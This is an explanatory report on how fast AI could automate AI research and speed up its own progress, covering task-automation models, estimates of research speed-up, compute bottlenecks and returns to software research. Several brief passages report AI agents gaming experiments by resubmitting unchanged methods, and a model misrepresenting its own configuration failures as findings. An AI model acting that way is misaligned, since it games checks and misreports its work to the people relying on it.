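S is the efficiency of AI software, and S′ is how fast it rises. L is human labour, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1.

In the first equation, people work only on the tasks that AI can't yet do. When AI does half of the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour, and when AI does 99%, each gets a hundred times as much. The exponent α reduces this benefit because extra labour brings diminishing returns, and ζ does the same for computing power. The parameter β makes software harder to improve as it gets better. The second equation completes a feedback loop, because better software raises effective compute, which lets AI take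 over more tasks and frees people to work on the rest.

Kwa called the inputs educated guesses, based on other models and on asking around. He assumed that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year in January 2026 and that AI could then do 25% to 50% of the tasks. He also assumed that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. Several assumptions are deliberately cautious. For example, AI never reaches 100% of tasks in the model, and extra work on one task can't make up for a shortage on another.

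In the median simulation, AI passes 99% in late 2032 according to the summary of Kwa's note, or in mid-2032 according to its list of results. Kwa puts little weight on the exact date. It depends most on β and on how much more effective compute AI needs to take over more tasks. Going from 50% of tasks to 73% could take anywhere from 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute. Nobody can test the model on earlier years, because AI did so little of the research before 2025.

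Kwa's automation curve can also be used to estimate how long Forethought's transition takes, under either reading of the definition. In the second equation, the ratio f / (1 − f) rises with a fixed power of effective compute. The ratio has to rise ninefold for AI to go from 9% of tasks to 47%, and ninetyfold to go from 9% to 90%. The table is also an illustration, not a published forecast. It assumes that effective compute keeps growing 13-fold a year, the model's rate for January 2026.

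| Transition | If tasks are easy to automate | If tasks are hard to automate |
|---|---|---|
| 9% to 47% of tasks | 27 times the effective compute: 1.3 years | 10,000 times: 3.6 years |
| 9% to 90% of tasks | 850 times the effective compute: 2.6 years | 160 million times: 7.4 years |

Faster research would shorten all four periods, and slower growth in computing power after 2029 would lengthen the longer ones. Choosing a later end point doubles the length of the transition, and assuming that automation is harder almost triples it.

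The model also treats research as one kind of work and does not separately represent research taste, the ability to judge which problems and ideas are worth pursuing. If AI acquires taste much later than it learns to code, automating the last tasks could take longer than it would on a smooth curve. But in the AI Futures Model, research speeds up further when AI's taste exceeds that of people.

### Which research tasks AI already does

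Estimates of the current share differ widely because they measure different things. Kwa guesses that AI could take over 25% to 50% of people's tasks as of January 2026, which corresponds to researchers working 1.33 to 2 times as fast. At 50%, the literal version of Forethought's transition had already ended. Anthropic's figures cover only work that AI does with no more than broad human oversight, and they rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. By that measure, the transition began in mid-2026.

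On Kwa's curve, going from 1% to 26% would take at least 200 times as much effective compute, or about two years at the model's starting pace, but the jump took five months. The company's staff may have become more willing to leave AI unsupervised while the AI also became more able.

Coding is the part of AI research that has shifted furthest from humans to AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes AI doing a growing share of development work, though it can't yet design its own successor. Engineers there ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025, according to Fortune (2026). That number is hard to interpret, as the discussion around an analysis by Kwa shows. If researchers used to spend half their time on coding, and the other half is a strict bottleneck, even instant coding could only double their output. An eightfold rise in code therefore means either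 that AI has sped up much of the other work too, or that the extra code is less valuable than the old code was, because a team can try many more ideas when code is easier to produce without finding good ones any more often.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's staff survey of model use provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also objected that the report overlooked the chance of a large acceleration before AI could do all the research.

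AI can now run whole experiments when it has a clear score to improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to reduce ten known faults in small language models, such as deception and flattery of the user. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and checked its score before trying again. The best methods reduced all ten faults and still worked on larger models.

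The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. These ideas covered seven of the faults, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on every one, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because the people never saw results and could not revise their ideas, while the AI's score was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so partly luck. In a separate comparison, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own, which is more informative about who needs to set the direction.

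People still chose the faults and the tests. This was essential because agents that worked on only one test for a fault found methods that failed to generalise. Agents also cheated in about 2.4% of the runs, for example by resubmitting an unchanged method in case it scored higher by chance. The study therefore suggests that AI can automate the middle of a research project, after people choose what to measure and before they decide whether to believe the result.

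Models do much worse at judging which projects deserve attention. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had strong preferences. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Another human researcher would agree on an estimated 77%, and guessing would give 50%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, although both were among the best models at general tasks.

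With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points in either direction, so the results are weak evidence about which model is best. The human judgements used as the standard are also questionable, since the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals. Baig and colleagues raised agreement to 77% by adding a discussion and keeping only confident judgements with a clear gap in scores. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which suggests that part of its difficulty was comparing two answers to the same question.

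Two other tests suggest the same. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can spot unsound research proposals, using proposals derived from submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The models approved about 65% of the unsound ones. When told to be much stricter, they rejected about 85% of the unsound proposals, but their overall accuracy score rose only from 48.7% to 56.6%, so they were probably rejecting many sound ones too. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares the research directions that AI agents propose with those that human researchers went on to pursue. A mismatch is not necessarily a fault, since people may have missed something valuable, but experts who did not know the source judged the AI's unusual proposals less feasible and less likely to succeed than unusual human papers.

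The same unevenness appears within single models. Latent Space reports that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described it as the automated research intern he had wanted. The model scored 97.6% on the hardest versions of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave the same model ordinary tasks from their own organisation, including planning research projects. It met 65% of the requirements on average, level with the best of the other models. In a pilot experiment, it set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

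A score of 65% doesn't mean that AI has automated 65% of the work. Hong and colleagues point out that the model's work on every one of those tasks would have been sent back for revision if an employee had submitted it. The missing requirements may also be the hardest, and a task is automated when a model reliably meets all of them. Epoch AI removed one task, making basic charts, from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt and staff now partly automate the step. A model's scores can therefore rise for months with little effect on how people work, and then many tasks may become automatable at about the same time. That has not happened yet. The newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also fell short of the standard for employees when Hong tested them.

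These results fit Davidson's argument for a long gap better than they fit the comparison with chimpanzees, because the best models are far ahead of most people at some intellectual tasks and behind a competent employee at others. But they don't show that the gap will take long to close. Mistakes of judgement may also be the hardest to notice. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that research on making AI safe includes vague tasks that people struggle to supervise, so AI could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems catch. A company might then hand over the last research tasks before AI can do them well, and record the transition as complete while the research still needs human judgement.

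## Initial speed-up: how much faster research goes once AI does it

The initial speed-up is the pace of AI progress just after AI takes over the research, divided by the pace just before that transition began, when people still did almost all the research. Comparing the day before full automation with the day after would give a ratio close to 1 even in a very fast takeoff, because AI would already have been doing nearly all the work.

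Forethought thinks progress could become anywhere from 2 to 100 times as fast over the transition. For software alone, it cites estimates of 2 to 20 times and calls them very speculative. Davidson and Houlden (2025) make a more detailed estimate in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They use the pace of software progress between 2020 and 2024 to represent human-driven research. They also assume that computing power stops growing once AI takes over the research, so all further progress has to come from software.

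### How much labour full automation adds

"Full automation" can mean very different amounts of labour. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses the name ASARA ("AI Systems for AI R&D Automation") for AI that could replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. That covers both AI that could replace each researcher with one slightly better system, which would barely speed up research, and AI that could replace each researcher with a million far better ones, which would speed it up enormously.

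Davidson and Houlden therefore define ASARA as AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which gives 30 × 30 = 900 times as much labour. A company with 1,000 researchers would have 30,000 AI systems, each as capable as its average researcher, not its best. Real AI will have different strengths and weaknesses from people, so they also count any AI that speeds up progress by as much as this imaginary workforce would.

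The figure of 900 is a compromise. With a much weaker definition, such as 10 times the labour, the simulation would start earlier and progress would build up over several years, so the model would leave out a lot of growth in computing power. With a much stronger one, such as 100,000 times, AI would meet the definition only after much of the intelligence explosion had happened.

### Estimates for software

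Davidson and Houlden collected estimates from several methods:

| Method | Basis | Speed-up in software progress |
|---|---|---|
| Ask researchers for the total speed-up | Five researchers | 10 times |
| Ask researchers about each source of speed-up separately | Five researchers | 28 times |
| Ask researchers how much less compute would slow them down | Interviews, number of people not given | 21 times |
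| Add up specific gains, for a "superhuman coder" | Analysis in *AI 2027* | 5 times |
| Add up specific gains, for a "superhuman AI researcher" | Analysis in *AI 2027* | 417 times |
| Apply an economic formula | Assumed values | 15 times |

The five researchers estimated the speed-up in AI progress as a whole. Their direct answers ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. When they considered sources such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments one by one, the mean rose to 14. Davidson and Houlden doubled both means because they assume that software has supplied only half of recent progress. If software alone has to make overall progress 5 times as fast, software progress must be 10 times as fast.

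The estimate of 21 comes from the research behind *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues. The researchers they interviewed thought that a tenfold cut in compute would slow their progress by 40%. ASARA would have 900 times less compute per unit of labour. If every tenfold cut slowed progress by another 40%, each unit of labour would work at about 22% of its former pace, and 900 times as much labour would speed up research roughly 200-fold. The estimate of 21 also depends on several other assumptions, which evidently matter at least as much as the interviews.

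*AI 2027*'s breakdown covers smaller and better experiments, better choices of what to try, and less wasted compute. Its superhuman coder matches the best human coders but may lag in research taste. Davidson and Houlden consider it roughly comparable to ASARA. The superhuman AI researcher matches the best human researcher at everything, with the same number of copies and thinking speed as ASARA. The difference between 5 and 417 therefore comes from research ability, which the figure of 900 leaves out.

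The economic formula makes its assumptions easiest to inspect. It treats labour and compute as equally important, so each has an exponent of 0.5. It also reduces the benefit of extra copies with an exponent of 0.6, because researchers who work in parallel duplicate one another's efforts or have to wait for one another's results. Faster thinking has no such penalty. With compute held fixed, the calculation is:

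- 30 times as many researchers: 30^(0.6 × 0.5) = 30^0.3 ≈ 2.8
- 30 times the thinking speed: 30^0.5 ≈ 5.5
- both together: 2.8 × 5.5 ≈ 15

Without the crowding penalty, research would go 900^0.5, or 30, times as fast. The split between copies and speed also matters. By the same formula, 900 copies of each researcher at human speed would make research only 7.7 times as fast, while one copy of each at 900 times human speed would make it 30 times as fast.

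The exponent for labour is uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a company divides its research budget efficiently, an input's exponent equals its share of the spending. The paper cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. An exponent of one third for labour would reduce the speed-up from 15 to about 6.

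Davidson and Houlden also suggest imagining the opposite of ASARA, where an AI company has only a thirtieth of its current researchers, each thinking at a thirtieth of normal speed. The formula implies that this company would make progress at one fifteenth of its former pace. Anyone who expects it to do much worse should expect more than a 15-fold gain from ASARA, if the relationship is the same in both directions.

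From all this, they chose a range of 2 to 32 times for the initial speed-up, with a median of 8. Every doubling within the range is equally likely, so a speed-up between 2 and 4 is as probable as one between 16 and 32. This is a judgement, and they acknowledge "massive uncertainty" about it. They assume that software had recently been doubling every three months, where a doubling means that a company can run twice as many AI systems on the same chips, or gains an equally useful improvement in their ability or speed. Software would then double every six or seven weeks with a speed-up of 2, every 11 days with a speed-up of 8, and every three days with a speed-up of 32. Since software had supplied only half of the earlier progress, the median speed-up makes AI progress as a whole 4 times as fast if computing power stays fixed.

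### Estimates for chips

Forethought expects smaller gains in hardware. It cites interviews about how far improved chip design could raise computing power per dollar. Interviewees thought a narrow AI designer working at 100 times human speed could raise it by a factor of 1.5 to 4 within a year, which would make hardware progress 2 to 4 times as fast. A perfect chip design might raise it by a factor of 10 to 100 or more. If that happened over two years, hardware progress would be 4 to 14 times as fast. Better manufacturing technology would add to these gains, but engineers would still have to build new machines and install them in factories.

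The initial speed-up is probably smallest for chip production, because a new factory takes years to build. The pace before the transition may also be unusually high, because companies can rapidly expand AI training for a while by using a larger share of the world's existing chips. That growth can't continue once the share reaches 100%, but any speed-up from robots that build factories would still be measured against it.

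### The compute bottleneck

The biggest objection to a large speed-up in software is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas. Testing a training method requires training models with it. A company with 900 times as much labour but the same chips could have far more ideas than it could test.

How much this matters depends on how well labour can replace compute. Economists measure this substitutability by the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which a company raises its compute per researcher when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. If the elasticity is below 1, the two inputs are complements, and a shortage of compute limits the pace of research however much labour there is. If it is 1 or more, additional labour can raise the pace without limit.

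A standard formula expresses this. If K is compute, L is labour, Y is the pace of progress, and labour and compute have equal weight, then:

Y = (0.5 × K^ρ + 0.5 × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ equals 1 − 1/elasticity. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5, so ρ is −1, and labour rises from 1 to 900 while compute stays at 1. The average of 1 and 1/900 is just over 0.5, and its reciprocal is just under 2. So 900 times the labour doesn't quite double the pace of research, and no larger amount would double it either.

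Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, calculates the maximum pace for several values of ρ. The third column of this table applies the same formula to ASARA's 900-fold increase in labour, before any penalty for crowding.

| Elasticity of substitution | ρ | Speed-up from 900 times the labour | Speed-up from unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
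| 0.5 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 17 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 0 | 30 | no limit |

The formula that gives 15 assumes an elasticity of exactly 1, so it rules out a hard limit. According to Davidson, economists' estimates for other parts of the economy correspond to ρ between −1.2 and −0.15, which would cap the speed-up at between about 2 and 100. Epoch AI's version of the objection used an elasticity estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing. This would limit the speed-up to about 6, below Davidson and Houlden's median.

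These limits also depend on giving labour and compute equal weight. With an elasticity of 0.5, the maximum would be 10 if labour had 90% of the weight, and 1.5 if it had a third.

### Attempts to estimate the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity for AI companies themselves. They used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They inferred the elasticity from how far the companies shifted from researchers towards compute as compute became much cheaper relative to wages. The shift was large, which gave an estimate of 2.58. At that value, labour could easily replace compute, and compute would set no hard limit on the speed-up.

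But AI models also grew during those years, and a cheap experiment on a small model may be a poor guide to how a large one behaves. In an alternative version, Whitfill and Wu replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Each of these experiments had become more expensive relative to wages, even though compute had become cheaper. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is not statistically different from zero. At zero, additional researchers would be useless without more experiments.

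The data are too weak to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute at each company, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments as constant, so they warn that the lower estimate could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in the same year, in which experiments took 90% of research and development compute and final training runs took 10%. An error in the ratio wouldn't affect the result if the true ratio had stayed the same over time, but nobody has shown that it did. The headcounts also include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

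Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive. They propose that AI companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, then compare their progress. This would be expensive, though less so if companies varied AI labour instead of human labour. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Ho and Whitfill also call for randomised compute budgets in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). More recent theory hasn't resolved the question either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research tasks as complements but leaves the compute needed for experiments to future work.

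### Davidson's reply

Davidson accepts that compute could become a hard limit but thinks estimates from other industries exaggerate the problem. They typically come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while ASARA would raise it by a factor of hundreds. They also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not of having workers who are cleverer or think faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one.

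Davidson adds that the relevant input is experiments, and that better algorithms allow more experiments on the same chips. A sceptic could reply that the experiments that matter are close in size to the largest training runs, which grow as algorithms improve. Davidson answers that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen sharply over the past ten years, because training runs have grown faster than the supply of compute. Software progress didn't slow over that period, as it should have if these experiments were the bottleneck.

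Estimates of the elasticity also tend to be higher over longer periods, possibly because firms eventually invent production methods that suit the labour and equipment they have. People might take decades to reorganise research like this, but fast-thinking AI might need only days or weeks. It could rely on small experiments, stop unpromising ones early, or improve the tools around a model without retraining it, and only one of these approaches has to work for it to avoid the bottleneck.

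Davidson also thinks the implied limits are too low. He finds a maximum speed-up below 10 implausible with trillions of superintelligent researchers, and he doubts any maximum below 30. He bases this judgement partly on conversations with AI researchers about what they would do with abundant labour. It isn't independent evidence for a large speed-up, because it starts from an opinion about how large the speed-up could be. The point about extrapolation is stronger, but it casts equal doubt on elasticities of 1 and 0.7.

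His best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. In that range, ASARA's labour would speed up software progress by 10 to 30 times before accounting for crowding, and by about 7 to 15 times after. The bottleneck would then at most halve the initial speed-up. It would matter far more later, once AI labour had grown another hundredfold or more.

### What researchers have measured so far

Nobody can measure the effect of ASARA before it exists, but several studies have measured how current AI affects people's work. In METR's first experiment, in early 2025, 16 experienced software developers worked on their own open-source projects, with AI tools allowed on a random subset of tasks. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers believed that AI had saved them time, overestimating its benefit by about 40 percentage points.

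METR (2026) began a larger experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time tasks took by 18% for ten developers from the original study, with a 95% confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 newcomers, the reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. These estimates of the reduction are probably too low, because some developers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. Others ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure the time spent on each task.

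Surveys avoid that problem but depend on how well people can imagine working without AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. On one version of the question, the median respondent reported producing 1.3 times as much value in March 2025 and 2 times as much in March 2026, and the median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5 times. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier overestimates, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR could check the public work of two people who claimed to produce at least ten times as much value, and was confident both were exaggerating.

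Figures from AI companies are higher. In an early 2026 poll, 130 Anthropic employees put their productivity gain at about fourfold, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely an overestimate. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) mentions informal reports from Anthropic staff of about 12-fold by November. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, which shows how quickly its use has spread but not how much it has helped.

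METR's assessment of Anthropic comes closest to measuring the initial speed-up directly, because it compares the pace at which models improve. Its central estimate was that this pace had roughly doubled. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

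Forecasters had not expected such a speed-up so soon. In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) how likely it was that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Anthropic has not reached a threefold increase in that growth rate, but it may be well on the way, with more than two years left.

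### Why saving time is not the same as speeding up progress

A 12-fold gain for each researcher and a doubling of overall progress can both be true, because much of the individual gain doesn't speed up the development of the next model. Researchers use some of it for work that wasn't worth doing before. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours of a 40-hour week building a website with AI. The website would have taken 120 hours without AI, so with the other 36 hours of work, the researcher did 156 hours' worth in 40, which is 3.9 times as fast. But if the website adds little to the research, the value of the week's work has barely changed.

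Research also has stages that AI may not speed up, such as testing. An idea adds nothing to progress until someone has found out whether it works, so a researcher who comes up with twice as many ideas but can't run more tests will mostly build up a longer backlog.

AI research needs compute to run tests, and better software is only part of what improves models. We can roughly estimate how much these factors matter from METR's survey figures and Davidson and Houlden's assumptions. Suppose every researcher works three times as fast and produces twice as much value. With compute fixed and an exponent of 0.5 for labour, software improves √2, or about 1.4, times as fast. If software accounts for half of AI progress and the other half continues at its old pace, overall progress speeds up by only about 20%. If researchers produce only 1.4 times as much value, the survey's lower figure, overall progress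 speeds up by 9%.

Cotra makes the same calculation in reverse. If progress at Anthropic has doubled and training compute isn't responsible, software must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. AI may not have caused all of that speed-up, so she uses a range of 2 to 3. Squaring this gives the increase in labour that AI would have to provide, 4 to 9 times. She raises this to about 10, since faster research has also used up the easier improvements more quickly. This is close to the 12-fold gain that staff report, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the squaring step assumes an elasticity of 1 and the gain in value could be much smaller if staff were describing speed.

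Cotra's estimate for software also offers a hint, but only a hint, that the compute bottleneck is weaker than the most pessimistic estimates imply. If the elasticity were 0.5, with labour and compute equally weighted, no amount of AI labour could more than double the pace of software progress without extra compute for experiments. A pace 2.5 to 3 times as fast would already exceed that limit, although METR's range is wide enough that the true figure could be below it.

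A tenfold increase in labour also meets the weak definition of full automation that Davidson and Houlden rejected. If Cotra is right, Anthropic has met that definition while people still direct most of the research, and ASARA would provide a further 90 times as much labour.

### The easy gains may already be gone

Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8, below most of their estimates, partly because weaker AI will have been speeding up research for some time before ASARA arrives. The weaker AI will already have fixed the obvious bugs, tuned the existing methods and tried the ideas that were easy to test, so ASARA will start with harder problems than researchers faced in 2024.

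Their own model gives a rough estimate of the effect. On their median assumptions, each tenfold improvement in software makes further improvements about 1.8 times as hard to find. If weaker AI has made software ten times better than people alone would have by the time ASARA arrives, the formula's speed-up of 15 falls to about 8.5.

Part of the speed-up also arrives before full automation. If software at Anthropic is already improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, an eightfold speed-up would require only about another threefold increase. People at the company would experience two moderate changes several years apart, or perhaps a steady climb, rather than the single large change that appears in a comparison with 2020–2024. The objection therefore implies a smaller jump at full automation but not a slower takeoff overall, because the easy improvements still happen, only earlier. Davidson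 and Houlden also ran a version of their model in which AI's contribution builds up gradually before ASARA, and their broad conclusions about the pace of progress held.

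## Acceleration: whether progress keeps getting faster after automation

AI progress could become eight times as fast when AI takes over the research, then slow down within a year. Progress keeps accelerating only if each improvement raises the AI workforce's output by more than it raises the difficulty of finding the next one.

### Why a feedback loop is not enough

Davidson and colleagues illustrate this with a system that reinvests part of its output, as an economy does when it uses some of its goods to build machines. The system has 200 units of input, produces 20 units of output and reinvests a tenth of that output, or 2 units, so its inputs grow by 1%. Once its inputs have doubled to 400 units, it must reinvest 4 units to grow by 1% again, so its output must also have doubled, to 40 units.

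If output has risen only to 30, the system reinvests 3 units and its inputs grow by 0.75%. If output has risen to 50, inputs grow by 1.25%. Both cases have a feedback loop, but growth accelerates only when doubling the inputs more than doubles the output. The human population met this condition over most of history, so its doubling time could shrink from 1,100 years to 40.

Research progress depends on cumulative effort, because technology builds on all the work so far. A company that doubles its staff overnight doesn't double what it has already invented. Two hundred people working for a year count as twice as much effort as a hundred people. The returns to research, r, are the number of times output doubles when cumulative effort doubles. Doubling the effort makes software four times as good if r is 2, but only about 41% better if r is 0.5.

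### The growth model

Davidson and Houlden derive the condition for acceleration from a growth law that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the economy as a whole. Their version has three equations:

S′ = a × R^λ × S^(1 − β)

R = (bL)^α × (cC)^(1 − α)

L = dS

S is the level of software and S′ is how fast it rises. R is the research input, which combines labour L with compute for experiments C. The letters a, b, c and d are constants. Three exponents do the work:

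- λ (lambda) reflects crowding among researchers. At their median value of 0.6, doubling the research input makes progress about 1.5 times as fast.
- β (beta) reflects ideas getting harder to find. At 0.25, each doubling of software cuts the growth rate that a given research input can produce by about 16%.
- α (alpha) is labour's share of the research input, which they set at 0.5.

The third equation completes the feedback loop by making labour proportional to software once AI does all the research. The two are proportional because software is measured by the number of AI workers it lets the same chips run, or by an equally useful gain in ability.

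To get from here to the condition, divide the first equation by S. That gives the growth rate of software:

S′/S = a × R^λ × S^(−β)

Then replace R with labour and compute, replace labour with dS, and hold compute fixed. All the constants merge into one:

S′/S = constant × S^(λα − β)

When software doubles, the AI workforce doubles too, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λα). Harder ideas divide it by 2^β. The time that software takes to double therefore changes by a factor of 2^(β − λα) with each doubling. It shrinks if λα is greater than β, or in other words if

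r = λα / β

is greater than 1. This ratio matches the earlier definition of r. If labour grows at a steady rate and compute is fixed, software settles at a growth rate r times as high.

The value of r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down. How quickly it does so also depends on the parallel-labour parameter p, which equals λα:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

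The table applies this rule with p at its median of 0.3 and assumes that r stays constant. The starting doubling time is 11.4 days, which corresponds to Davidson and Houlden's median speed-up of 8.

| r | Change in the doubling time at each doubling | Doubling time after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 37% longer | about 260 days |
| 0.8 | 5% longer | 19 days |
| 1 | none | 11 days |
| 1.2 | 3% shorter | 8 days |
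| 3.6 | 14% shorter | 2.5 days |

If r is 0.4, the eightfold speed-up disappears after seven doublings, about eight months in. The burst still matters a great deal, because software is by then 128 times as good. If r is 0.8, progress also slows down, but it stays far above its old pace for a long time.

Kwa's forecast of research automation uses an equation of the same kind, but its α corresponds to λα here. The differing uses of r are more confusing. Some papers, including *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, write the growth law as dA/dt = kA^r, where r is the whole exponent. In Davidson and Houlden's model that exponent is 1 + λα − β, or 1.05 on their median values, whereas their r is 1.2. Both quantities pass 1 at the same point, so they agree on whether progress accelerates. But anyone who read 1.2 as the exponent would expect each doubling to take 13% less time than the last,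 when the model implies 3% less.

The model also assumes that compute never becomes a hard limit. If it did, r would fall towards zero as the AI workforce grew.

### Estimates from past software

When research inputs and outputs both grow at steady rates, we can estimate only the ratio of output growth to input growth, r, from historical data. We can't separate the effect of crowding from the difficulty of finding ideas, but acceleration depends on the ratio. Forethought argues that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which would put r above 1.

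Most of the evidence comes from *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), which estimates r for several kinds of software, including SAT solvers, which work out whether a logical formula can be true, and linear programming, which finds the best way to allocate resources under constraints.

| Field | Period | Estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
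| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer chess | 2013–2024 | 0.83 | about 0.6 to 1.1 |

(The chess range is an approximation from the standard error.)

Only the range for SAT solvers lies wholly above 1, and that estimate has a weak basis. Erdil and colleagues derived the rate of progress by combining the usual two-year doubling time for hardware with the finding, reported in a paper's abstract, that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. Davidson and Houlden also mislabel some of these results in their appendix. They give 1.6 for Boolean satisfiability, the problem that SAT solvers address, but that figure is for reinforcement learning.

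For every field except chess, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of improvement. They measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers on the subject. The choice of whom to count can change the estimate of r considerably. A new field starts small, so its pool of researchers grows much faster than the wider community whose ideas it borrows, and faster growth in research effort means a lower r. Researchers also tend to join fields that already look promising, which makes it hard to tell whether their work caused the progress.

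Chess has much better data. Stockfish, an open-source chess program, has a long record of strength ratings, which Erdil and colleagues converted into 255 measurements of efficiency. For the input, they used the number of tests that volunteers' computers ran each day rather than the number of researchers. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so dividing one by the other gives an r of 2.4. Fitting the growth law to the full record gives 0.83. The simple ratio is reliable only when progress has settled into a steady state, and in chess it was about three times too high, which put it on the wrong side of the threshold. The other fields have too little data to check whether the ratio is also wrong there.

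Software seems to offer unusually good returns. For comparison, Erdil and colleagues estimated an r of about 0.25 for the American economy as a whole. Even that estimate assumes that research drives productivity, because they could not rule out from the data that their measure of research had no effect.

### Davidson and Houlden's adjustments

Davidson and Houlden start with a figure from computer vision because it has the best data of the fields close to modern AI. They then adjust the figure for how automated AI research would differ from past work on vision.

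| Adjustment | Reason | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Multiply by 2 | More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Multiply by 1.45 | The estimate leaves out fine-tuning, prompting and tools built around a model | 4 |
| Cut by a quarter | Compute for experiments would no longer grow | 3 |
| Multiply by 9/16 | Researchers would no longer get ever larger computers, on which new kinds of method become possible | 1.7 |
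| Subtract 0.5 | Returns will have fallen by 2030 as researchers use up the easier ideas | 1.2 |

The factor of 9/16 comes from two measurements of progress in image recognition. Epoch AI found that training efficiency doubled every 9 months. OpenAI held performance fixed, which removes much of the benefit of larger computers, and found a doubling time of 16 months.

The upward adjustments nearly triple the estimate and the downward ones cut it by about 70%, so the final estimate is close to the initial one. It is still imprecise, because one judgement can change it substantially. For the first adjustment, small machine-learning experiments suggest a factor of 1.7, while studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Davidson and Houlden chose 2. With every other step unchanged, a factor of 1.7 would give a final r of about 1.0, which means no acceleration, and 2.5 would give about 1.6, which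 means clear acceleration.

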